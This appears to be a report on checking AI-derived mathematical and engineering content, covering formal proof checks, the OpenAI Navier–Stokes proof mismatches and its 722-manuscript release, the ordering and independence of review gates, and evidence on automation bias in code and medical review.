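The second claim can be checked by hand. The slope of the function is (1 − x)e^(−x), which is positive before x = 1 and negative after it. The function therefore peaks at x = 1, where it equals 1/e, or about 0.3679. The claim is false if the author meant exactly 0.37, but true if the author meant a figure rounded to two decimal places, because the maximum then only has to lie between 0.365 and 0.375. The software split the claim into these two readings and tested both.

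| Claim | Wolfram Language | MATLAB | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 divides n³ − n | Proved | Proved, with one step outside the tool | Proved |
| The maximum is exactly 0.37 | Refuted | Inconclusive | Refuted |
| The maximum rounds to 0.37 | Proved | Inconclusive | Proved |

MATLAB found the point x = 1 and the value 1/e, but couldn't prove that the function is never larger elsewhere. A careless report might have listed this partial result as a third confirmation. MATLAB also couldn't prove the claim about n³ − n directly, so the code grouped whole numbers by their remainder when divided by 6 and checked each of the six groups. The reasoning that these groups cover every whole number was in a code comment, which MATLAB doesn't check. The back-translation flagged this step as only a partial match.

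No tool can determine which reading the author meant. If the author meant the exact value, the paper should print 1/e instead. Most mathematicians would assume within seconds that 0.37 is rounded, so the example shows how the procedure works more than how useful it is. The same ambiguity can have serious consequences in a drawing, where a wall thickness of "3 mm" might allow anything from 2.5 to 3.5 mm unless the designer gives a tolerance.

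Eigner and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this run. One AI system, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the formulations for all three tools and the back-translations, so it could have made the same misreading three times. They did not run the audit on the example, so the perturbation tests, severity grades and five verdicts did not contribute to the result. They also have not measured how many mismatches the procedure finds, how long it takes, or what a careful reader would find without it. They suggest testing it next on claims with known verdicts. The procedure is a sensible checklist, but there is no evidence yet that it works better than a simpler one.

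### Four derivatives or five in the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, a question with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can. The company's unreleased model found the solution in about 88 hours, and formalising and checking it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean version.

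Bastounis and colleagues compared the written proof with the Lean code and found that they differ. One step of the written proof concerns an equation Nφ = F, where N is a differential operator, F is a known smooth function, and φ is the solution. The step bounds the size of φ and its derivatives by the size of F and its derivatives. In the written proof, controlling the first m derivatives of φ requires control of m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires m + 5, so it is weaker.

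The Lean proof needs an extra derivative because it adds up waves differently. Both proofs break F into waves of different frequencies k. Each bounded derivative of F shrinks the high-frequency waves by one more power of the frequency, while solving the equation for φ loses one power. With four extra derivatives, three powers are left. The sum of 1/(1 + |k|)³ over all whole-number frequencies in two dimensions is finite, so the paper's bound works. The Lean proof instead uses a sum with a fourth power, so it needs a fifth derivative.

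Bastounis and colleagues describe a second mismatch, in a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean version depends on a quantity that doesn't appear in the paper's bound, and its proof uses a substantially different argument.

These mismatches show that Lean has not checked the written proof as it stands. In Eigner and colleagues' terms, the paper's bound on φ would get the verdict "statement changed". Its severity is less clear, because they rate a differing number as major and a changed statement as critical, and here the differing number changed the statement.

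The mismatches don't show that the paper's bound is false, and Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. The mismatches also don't cast doubt on the final theorem, because the Lean code proves it using its own weaker bound. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the code shows the theorem is correct. Requiring a fifth derivative shouldn't exclude any function the step covers, because a smooth function has derivatives of every order.

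That conclusion still depends on the final Lean statement meaning what mathematicians take it to mean, and neither mismatch tests this. A reviewer would need to compare its definitions of "smooth" and "solution" with those in the official problem. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the Lean code repository, describes two results, one for fluid filling all of space and one for a periodic flow. Both allow an external force on the fluid, and OpenAI matches them to two of the alternatives in the official problem. A summary that left out the force would overstate what OpenAI claims to have proved.

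Neither OpenAI nor outside mathematicians appear to have published a reply to the comparison. The two cases can't show how common such mismatches are. Bastounis and colleagues suspect there are more, and describe checking them by hand as delicate and very time-consuming.

### Why no program can translate faithfully every time

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI system can always translate mathematical text faithfully. In their example, a textbook author writes down a polynomial p(n, x₁, x₂, …) and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

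The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if N exists. Suppose the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n. Then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n, so there is no smallest n without a solution, and N doesn't exist. Lean's operation for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation would make N equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean would accept a statement about a number the author failed to define.

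A faithful translator should refuse this case but translate others in which N exists. To get every case right, it would have to determine, for any polynomial, whether some n leaves the equation without a solution, which no program can do. This is even harder than determining whether any given program will eventually stop (the halting problem), which is also impossible in general. Definitions with more layers of "for every" and "there is" are harder still, with no upper limit.

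The result applies only to a translator that must always answer, either with a faithful translation or by stating that none exists. It doesn't rule out a translator that sometimes reports that it can't tell, which is why the procedure above includes "undecided" as a verdict. In practice, the translator could also add "assuming that N exists" to the formal statement and tell the author. The result also doesn't show how often ordinary papers cause trouble, since few authors define a number in this way.

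Eigner and colleagues argue that a person has to settle fidelity because no algorithm always can. This is a weak reason for keeping a person involved, because a person who follows a fixed method would fail on the same polynomials. A better reason is that many ambiguities depend on what the author meant. The limit on algorithms doesn't prevent the person who wrote "0.37" from saying whether the figure is rounded.

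### Over 700 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model and organised into 372 groups of related results. Eigner and colleagues, citing the company's repository, give the number as 719. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, which probably explains the difference.

When OpenAI made a smaller release in August, it stated in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff had helped to formalise the proofs in Lean and that it took responsibility for their correctness, which is close to a sign-off. In October, by contrast, it described the manuscripts as "raw research data" and warned that results without a Lean version might contain faults, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes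 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative said about half of the results had gone out without full verification.

About 42% of the main results have a Lean version. For these, a person still has to compare the formal statement with the manuscript's, but may not need to check the proof line by line if only the truth of the result matters. The written argument could differ from the formal one, as it does for Navier–Stokes. The other 58% need an expert to follow the reasoning in full.

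A sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. These 17 are about 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but they include only those with faults found early on, so the true share is probably higher. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, whereas Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI discovered the problems in an internal audit. Reviewers with limited time would do well to start with unformalised results on which others depend, because a fault there can spread.

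By late November, individual mathematicians had offered opinions, but there seems to have been no systematic outside review. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain possibly serious errors. An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

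Some of the manuscripts may be too badly written to review. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile did tell reporters that the papers he had looked at cited other authors better. An unreadable paper can still be right, and Lean could confirm its main theorem, but experts who can't follow the written argument can't check its argument fidelity or learn much from it.

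OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well. Reviewers would find it even more useful to know how often the model offered a wrong proof, because that would help them judge how far to trust the proofs nobody has checked.

### Reruns of an analysis and physical tests

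The gap between claim and artefact also appears when somebody reruns an analysis. Jiang and colleagues distinguish rebuilding a formal artefact, rerunning the process that produced it, and reconstructing the argument independently. Similar distinctions apply to a statistical result. Rerunning the original script tests whether it gives the reported number. Writing a new script from the paper's description also tests whether the described method produces that number.

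Suppose the supplier of the housing's polymer claims that an additive makes it stronger after a year outdoors, with p = 0.03 "after correction for multiple comparisons". An AI-written script compares treated and untreated strips on five properties, and strength gives p = 0.03. A second analyst reruns the script and gets the same number, but the script made no correction. Even if the additive did nothing, five independent tests at the usual 0.05 threshold would produce at least one apparent effect about 23% of the time. A simple correction divides the threshold by five, to 0.01, and the result no longer passes.

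A second statistics package wouldn't help if both analyses left out the correction. Eigner and colleagues describe, but have not evaluated, a statistical toolchain that runs each analysis in both Python and R and compares the numbers closely. It applies a correction only if the analysis plan asks for one. Agreement between the two programs shows only that the calculation is right for that plan, so a person still has to compare the plan with the claim. A literal back-translation of the script would help here, because "the script tests five properties without correction" plainly contradicts the supplier's wording.

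A physical test can fail in the same way if the test sample doesn't match the requirement. Suppose the sensor weighs two kilograms and sits on a shelf inside the housing. The requirement reads: "With the sensor in place, the shelf shall sag by less than 1 mm after 1,000 hours at 120 °C." An AI system drafts a test plan that leaves out the sensor. The laboratory heats an empty housing for 1,000 hours, measures almost no sag, and reports a pass.

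The reviewer can estimate how much the missing weight matters. If the shelf projects from the wall and carries the load at its tip, its sag is

δ = F × L³ / (3 × E × I)

where F is the load, L is the length of the shelf, E is the stiffness of the material, and I depends on the shelf's width and thickness. For a shelf 60 millimetres long, 30 wide and 10 thick, with a stiffness of 2,400 megapascals, the sensor's weight of about 20 newtons causes a sag of 0.24 millimetres at first. Hot plastic under a steady load keeps deforming, which engineers can treat as a loss of stiffness. If the stiffness falls to a tenth over the 1,000 hours, the sag grows to 2.4 millimetres, well over the limit. An empty shelf bends only under its own weight and would sag by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

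Even if the laboratory controlled the oven and measured the shelf perfectly, the test shows only that the shelf barely sagged when the housing was empty. The requirement remains unverified because the shelf wasn't carrying the sensor's weight. The reviewer should return the report and ask for a test with the sensor, or an equal weight, in place.

The company might instead decide to mount the sensor on the metal frame, so that the shelf carries nothing. Someone with authority over the requirement would then have to check that the buyer can still use the housing and approve a new version of the requirement. That would make the test of the empty shelf relevant. The laboratory can't change the requirement by leaving out the weight, nor can the AI system by drafting a different test.

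## In what order should the gates run, and how independent must the reviewers be?

The order of the gates mainly affects how much work reviewing takes, while the choice of reviewers affects how many defects get through. No published trial seems to compare whole sequences of gates on AI-derived content. The best evidence on second reviewers comes from breast screening and hospital medication checks, older practices that don't involve AI.

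### Three possible arrangements

Paper Pilot, the manuscript-drafting system by Jha and colleagues, runs its gates in roughly the order people write a paper. The manuscript owner approves the scope, literature, method, evidence and claims, then decides which comments from AI reviewers to accept, approves each section, and releases the manuscript. An owner who rejects the method doesn't have to check the claims that depend on it. But the same person decides at all eight gates, so an owner who misunderstands a source at the literature gate will probably repeat the mistake at later gates.

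Jha and colleagues tried the gates only by writing their own paper with them. Their summary log covers nine drafting steps and lists no rejected section. For the last six steps, the owner's recorded input was only a request for the next section. That doesn't show that the owner approved carelessly, because the approvals are in a separate public repository. But the demonstration doesn't show that the gates catch defects. They also didn't measure how much work eight gates create for the owner. Their record format allows a "delegated human reviewer" to approve a claim, so an organisation could bring in separate reviewers without redesigning the system.

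Liu and colleagues propose a three-stage pipeline that runs the quickest checks first. It reviews research packages that contain machine-readable claims, code and results. In the conceptual stage, which takes minutes, software confirms that every claim points to an experiment, and an AI auditor judges whether the evidence suits the claim. In the reproduction stage, which takes hours to days, another AI agent reruns small versions of the most important experiments without seeing the reported numbers. Human reviewers then spend days to weeks judging whether the work is significant and new, and settling any AI findings that the authors contest.

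That last rule leaves a gap because authors will contest a finding that wrongly counts against them but have no reason to contest a check that wrongly passed their work. The human reviewers therefore need authority to reopen the automated stages even when nobody complains.

The third arrangement uses a different reviewer at each of the four gates. Each question goes to someone who knows the subject, and one reviewer's misunderstanding is less likely to affect the other reviews. Organisations have long used separate reviewers for some of these questions.

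| Arrangement | Order | Who decides | What people have tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper Pilot | From scope to final release | One manuscript owner, at all eight gates | Drafting rules in a benchmark, and the gates on the team's own paper |
| Three-stage pipeline | Quickest first | Software and AI agents, then human reviewers | The automated checks, but not the human stage |
| Four gates with separate reviewers | Chosen by the organisation | A different person at each gate | Single gates, mostly without AI |

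### Which gate should go first?

If a rejected draft goes no further, each gate saves the cost of the later ones whenever it rejects something. The best first gate is therefore cheap and likely to reject. Suppose two neighbouring gates, A and B, cost c_A and c_B hours and reject shares p_A and p_B of the drafts that reach them. With A first, the expected cost is

c_A + (1 − p_A) × c_B

and with B first it is

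c_B + (1 − p_B) × c_A

The first expression is smaller when

c_A / p_A < c_B / p_B

Swapping A and B doesn't affect the cost of any other gate, because the same share of drafts survives the pair in either order. If a gate has a higher ratio of cost to rejection rate than the gate directly after it, swapping the two saves money. The cheapest order therefore runs from the lowest ratio to the highest, provided that the gates reject drafts independently of one another.

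Here is an example with invented figures:

| Gate | Hours | Rejection rate | Hours ÷ rejection rate | Drafts that reach it | Expected hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source fidelity | 1 | 30% | 3.3 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Scientific accuracy | 4 | 40% | 10 | 70% | 2.8 |
| Engineering review | 6 | 20% | 30 | 42% | 2.5 |
| Verification | 20 | 30% | 67 | 33.6% | 6.7 |

In this order, a draft takes 13.0 hours of review on average. In the reverse order it takes 26.8 hours, because every draft gets the 20-hour verification, including the two thirds that another gate would have rejected. The same 23.5% of drafts pass in either order.

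A longer gate should sometimes run before a shorter one. A two-hour gate that rejects only 5% of drafts has a ratio of 40, so it should come after the six-hour engineering review. That order saves very little time (the pair takes 7.6 hours instead of 7.7), so an organisation with rough estimates needn't worry about close calls. In other cases the order is obvious. The structural check in Liu and colleagues' pipeline should run early because it takes seconds and none of the 30 research packages they built passed it the first time.

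Safety overrides the rule. The sensor housing requirement specifies 1,000 hours at 120 °C with the sensor in place. If the sensor contains a lithium battery, it could catch fire in the oven, so an engineering reviewer should see the test plan before the laboratory starts, whatever the ratios are. Somebody should also check AI-written code for security before it runs on a machine that holds customer data.

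Dependence between gates can also change the order. One review may depend on another's result, as when a verification reviewer can't test the ten-year claim until somebody has settled its wording. Gates may also reject the same drafts. Suppose most of the drafts the accuracy reviewer would reject also misreport their sources. Once the source-fidelity gate has removed those, the accuracy reviewer might reject only 10% of the rest. The accuracy gate's ratio then rises from 10 to 40, and engineering review should probably come before it. When gates overlap, comparing ratios no longer guarantees the best order. But four gates have only 24 possible orders, so an organisation with good records can calculate the cost of each.

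The rule also assumes that a refusal is final, but drafters correct many drafts and resubmit them, and a late correction can undo earlier work. If the engineering reviewer asks for a different polymer, the sign-offs on the first polymer's sources are no longer useful. An engineer could reduce this risk by reviewing the frame drawing for ten minutes before anyone reads the papers.

An organisation can also run all the gates at once. In the example, every draft then takes 31 hours of reviewing, but a sound draft gets its last verdict after 20 hours instead of 31. This is worthwhile when most drafts pass or the deadline matters more than the reviewers' time.

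### What extra reviewers add

If three reviewers each catch 60% of defects in the same content, and their misses are independent, 6.4% of defects (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) get past all three.

Reviewers' misses are usually correlated, because some defects are harder to see than others. Suppose every reviewer catches the easy half of the defects but only 20% of the hard half. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall, but three reviewers together now miss 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of the hard half, or 25.6% of all defects.

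| Reviewers | Defects missed if all are equally hard | Defects missed if half are easy and half are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 32% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 25.6% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 5.4% |

In the second case it takes ten reviewers to do better than 6.4%, because the reviewers find the same things difficult, even if they have never met or seen each other's notes. Eigner and colleagues point out that software programs developed independently by different people also tend to fail in correlated ways. A reviewer with a different background or method, who finds different things difficult, is therefore more useful than another one like the first.

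The miss rates of specialised gates can't be multiplied in the same way, because each gate looks for a different kind of defect. The engineering reviewer isn't comparing claims with papers, for example, so only one reviewer may be competent to find a source error. Suppose a draft has 25 defects of each of four kinds, and each gate catches 60% of its own kind. Each gate then misses ten, so 40 of the 100 defects escape, whereas multiplying the miss rates (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) would give only 2.6%. Even if every reviewer also noticed 5% of the defects that belong to the other gates, about 34 would still escape.

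Specialised gates are still worth having, since a reviewer who looks for one kind of defect probably finds more of that kind. An organisation that can add a fifth reviewer should put that person at the gate where a missed defect would do the most harm. The number of defects missed at that gate would fall from ten to four if all defects are equally hard to find, or to eight if half are easy and half are hard.

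False rejections accumulate across specialised gates because sound content has to pass every one. If each gate wrongly rejects 5% of sound drafts, four gates together reject 18.5%. If each gate instead has three reviewers, each with that 5% error rate and able to reject a draft alone, the total rises to 46%. An organisation that keeps adding reviewers may lose nearly half its good work while many of the hard defects still get through.

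### Second readers in breast screening

Breast screening is one of the few fields where large studies have measured what a second reviewer adds. In much of Europe, two readers examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms that two people read without seeing each other's decisions. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, which increased the cancers found by 13% and the false alarms by 23%. Of the second readers' extra recalls, 13% found cancer, compared with 21% of the first readers' recalls. A second reading may well be worthwhile for detecting cancer, but less so for catching a wrong page number.

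It also matters whether the second reader sees the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* used data on 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres, where all disagreements between readers went to arbitration. When the first reader recalled a woman, the second was more likely to agree if they could see that decision. With blinded second readers, the odds of recall were about 8% lower (odds ratio 0.923, 95% credible interval 0.864 to 0.986), and there was no clear difference in the number of cancers found. The share of recalled women who had cancer was 22.1% with blinding and 20.6% without. This was a cohort study, so the blinded and unblinded readings may have differed in other ways.

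These results seem to conflict with earlier research. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, blinded readers recall more women and find more cancers than unblinded ones. Arbitration may explain the difference. If the second reader follows the first reader's doubtful decision to recall a woman, the two agree and no third person reviews the case. A blinded second reader is more likely to disagree, and the arbiter can then decide that the woman doesn't need further tests. Blinding therefore seems to work best when an organisation has a good way to settle the extra disagreements.

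UK reporting systems let second readers see the first opinion. A review gate would be safer if it hid the first verdict until the second reviewer had submitted theirs.

### Double checks on hospital wards

The evidence from medication checks is weaker. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications when two people checked and 2.98 when one did. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that so small a difference mattered clinically.

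*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking, but also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence of lower error rates overall. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* appears to describe the same review, but says it found that double-checking "is not an effective intervention". A source-fidelity reviewer should notice that the second statement is stronger. Most studies that compared single- and double-checking didn't define or investigate how well staff kept to independent checking, so they can't establish whether a properly independent check works.

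Staff often skip much of the double check. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which participants spotted or avoided a median of six of eight errors and hazards, but carried out a median of only one of the seven steps in the double check. Just under half checked the dose, and each of the other steps was done by fewer than 30%.

In other cases, the second person does check but already knows what answer to expect. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* distinguishes independent verification from "primed" confirmation, and warns that a completed record doesn't prove that anyone checked independently or attentively. A source-fidelity gate can fail in the same way. If the first reviewer writes "supported, see page 6", the second will turn to page 6, find something about 120 °C and agree. Two matching answers are better evidence if the second reviewer has to find the passage, write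 down its conditions and mark the claim without seeing the first reviewer's answer.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Blinding protects a reviewer from other reviewers' opinions, but not from the author's reasoning or the project's deadline. NASA's *IV&V Services Overview*, a guide to independent verification and validation, uses a definition from the engineering body IEEE that divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts. NASA's *SWE-141*, a requirement for independent review of software, turns these into working rules:

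| Kind | NASA's rule | What it could mean for the sensor housing |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The reviewers took no part in developing the product. | The reviewer did not write the prompt, choose the polymer or calculate the service life. |
| Managerial | The reviewers have a separate chain of command and decide what to examine, how and when. | The project manager cannot tell the reviewer to skip the metal frame. |
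| Financial | Someone outside the development organisation controls the review budget. | The project cannot save money by shortening the review. |

For AI-derived content, technical independence should also include independence from the model's reasoning. A reviewer who first reads the model's explanation of why a source supports a claim will find it harder to read the source afresh. A second AI system isn't automatically independent, since it may miss the same errors as the first.

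Independent reviewers can still talk to the project team. At NASA they attend milestone reviews and technical meetings, which they need to understand the product. But they have to form their own view of it and choose their own questions.

Paper Pilot's owner has very little independence of any kind. The owner supplies the evidence, directs the drafting and decides when the manuscript is ready. That may be acceptable for an author's quality control before journal submission, because an editor and referees will review the manuscript afterwards. It would be a poor arrangement for content that goes straight into use.

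NASA requires fully independent review only for some projects. These include human spaceflight, projects that cost more than $1 billion over their lifetime, those with significant radioactive content, some smaller projects with valuable or risky payloads, and any others that managers select. For these projects, the reviewing organisation can't belong to a company associated with the developer, and even a perceived conflict of interest disqualifies it.

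NASA supports these rules by citing past failures, including the 1999 loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, which it blames largely on software problems and a lack of comprehensive independent validation. Such cases show how much damage a missed defect can do, but not how often an independent team would have caught it. There seems to be little direct evidence on how many more defects reviewers find when they have a separate manager or budget.

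Technical independence at every gate is a sensible minimum, since it requires little more than asking a colleague who didn't work on the draft. Managerial independence becomes important when a refusal would be expensive for the reviewer's manager. For the housing, that is before the company orders the steel mould. Full financial independence is probably worth the trouble only when a defect could injure people or ruin the organisation.

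### What happens when reviewers disagree?

Reviewers at the same gate should each record a decision and the reasons for it before seeing anyone else's. They can then compare findings, which often resolves disagreements. For example, if one reviewer saw that the polymer test lasted six hours and the other overlooked it, they can check the paper together.

A majority vote is a bad way to settle such differences. Suppose again that each of three reviewers catches 60% of defects and wrongly rejects 5% of sound drafts. If rejection needs two votes, false rejections fall to 0.7%, but 35% of defects get through even if all are equally hard to catch. If half are easy and half are hard, 45% get through, compared with 40% for a single reviewer. Most reviewers miss a hard defect, so they outvote the one who finds it.

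An arbiter can look at the evidence for the defect instead of counting opinions. Two reviewers might agree that a housing could crack after several hundred cold nights but disagree about whether the crack would let water reach the electronics. The arbiter in this case should know about mouldings and see both reviewers' written reasons, preferably without knowing which reviewer is more senior. If nobody available knows enough, the question goes to an outside specialist, and the draft is held until the specialist answers.

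This procedure only makes sense within one gate, since reviewers at different gates can reach opposite verdicts on a claim and both be right.

Drafters also need a way to appeal, because some refusals will be mistaken. Appeals should go to one arbiter who sees the original refusal. If drafters can instead keep submitting the same draft to new reviewers, a defect that each reviewer has a 60% chance of catching will get past at least one of three reviewers 78% of the time. AI makes resubmitting easier, since a drafter can reword a rejected proposal in seconds and present it as new.

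### Who may override a refusal?

The people under most pressure to release something should not be able to override the gate. In a 1993 assessment of Space Shuttle software, the National Academies observed that critical deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to cut independent review when they should be extending it. NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance must approve any reduction in independent review, so a project manager can't decide alone. A project that meets the criteria for independent review but can't get NASA funding for it has to pay for it another way or obtain a formal waiver. These rules concern skipping or reducing a review, but the same reasoning applies to overruling one.

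In Paper Pilot, the owner can override any AI reviewer, and must do so if the reviewer misrepresents a source, approves an unsupported claim or suppresses uncertainty. This is a good rule for advice from software, but it doesn't protect against an owner who is wrong or in a hurry, because no other person can reject the owner's decision.

When a gate has separate reviewers, the power to override a refusal should belong to someone outside the project who has authority over the risk and understands the reviewer's objection. That person should sign off on the override in their own name, explain the decision in writing, and leave the original refusal on record. If the refusal was based on a no-pass criterion, the organisation should either apply the criterion or change it openly for all content. Otherwise, people will learn that they can ignore the criterion when a deadline is close enough.

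Someone who overrides a reviewer can accept the risk, but the reviewer's finding still stands. The head of the company may decide to sell the housing before the ageing tests are complete, perhaps because a customer wants a trial batch and understands that it might fail. The company still can't tell that customer that the housing will last ten years, because the evidence for that claim hasn't improved since the reviewer rejected it.

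## Why do reviewers approve content they should reject?

Reviewers who approve faulty content have often checked it in some way, found nothing wrong and felt sure of their decision. The best recent evidence comes from experiments in which programmers or doctors judged language model output. Many of the ideas behind those experiments come from older research on automated aids and on searching for rare objects. Each study covered one kind of decision, and none tested a complete four-gate system.

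### A bill that ignored refunds

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. A coding agent wrote every solution, and the participants could inspect, test and change it before handing it over. Two solutions were correct, two had a fault that the automated checks exposed, and two had a "silent" defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

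In one task, an agent wrote code to total a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. The other reviews failed at different points:

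| How far the review got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automated checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but one unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

When participants tested a risk specific to the task, they fixed 26 of 40 defects. In the 31 tasks where they didn't, they fixed two. Better programmers may be more likely to run such tests, so the gap doesn't show how much the tests themselves helped.

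Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks in which the defect remained. Asking how thoroughly they had checked was somewhat more useful. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed.

The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The participants also knew that their mistakes would have no serious consequences.

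### Automation bias

People tend to check a machine's work less carefully when it is usually right, because checking takes attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) traces this idea to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the military. People were especially likely to skip checking when they had a lot to think about. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error: following wrong advice, and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

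*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the clearest trial with a language model, conducted in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

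Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores average all six cases, so if the flawed advice lowered scores only in those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points.

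The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice lowered their accuracy below the baseline.

Experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms. The suggested category was correct for the first ten, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

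| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers made up the suggestions and presented them as the output of a new AI product, so these figures don't show how often radiologists would make mistakes with a real product.

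Other studies found much weaker effects. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after seeing the model's answer in only 0.6% of observations. But the model was wrong in just 120 of 5,264 observations, so pathologists saw few wrong answers they could adopt. The trial counted 12 cases in which adopting a wrong answer made a pathologist less accurate, or one in ten of the model's errors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas five of the nine recruited online workers with no stake in the answer.

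A randomised trial supports at least one countermeasure. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light, and the true benefit could be very small. The result suggests that telling reviewers which items are suspect can help even those who already know that models make mistakes.

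### Does good writing make errors harder to see?

People often take fluent, confident writing as a sign that the writer knows the subject, so the uniform fluency of AI prose may mislead reviewers.

It is plausible that reviewers miss more errors in fluent prose, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly. The physicians in Pakistan followed fluent wrong advice, but nobody gave a comparison group the same advice in clumsy prose. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on knowledge work in which fluent assistance made people feel they understood a great deal when they had learned the least. A proper test for a review gate would put identical errors into polished and awkward versions of a report and compare how many reviewers found in each.

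Until then, the best available countermeasure is to have reviewers record the specifics behind a claim rather than judge the prose. A reviewer who has to write down the temperature, duration and humidity of a test is less likely to approve "withstands 120 °C" because it reads well. In the coding experiment, specific tests exposed far more defects than general checks did, which indirectly supports this approach.

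### Rare defects

People are more likely to miss something if they seldom find it. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for a target that was present in 50%, 10% or 1% of displays. They missed 7%, 16% and 30% of the targets respectively. People who rarely find a target may learn to stop looking sooner. They may also demand stronger evidence before they report one.

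If the same miss rates applied to a review gate, better drafts would still mean fewer escapes, but the benefit would be smaller than expected:

| Items with a defect | Defects in 1,000 items | Miss rate | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

Reducing the defect rate tenfold, from 10% to 1%, would reduce the number of missed defects only about fivefold.

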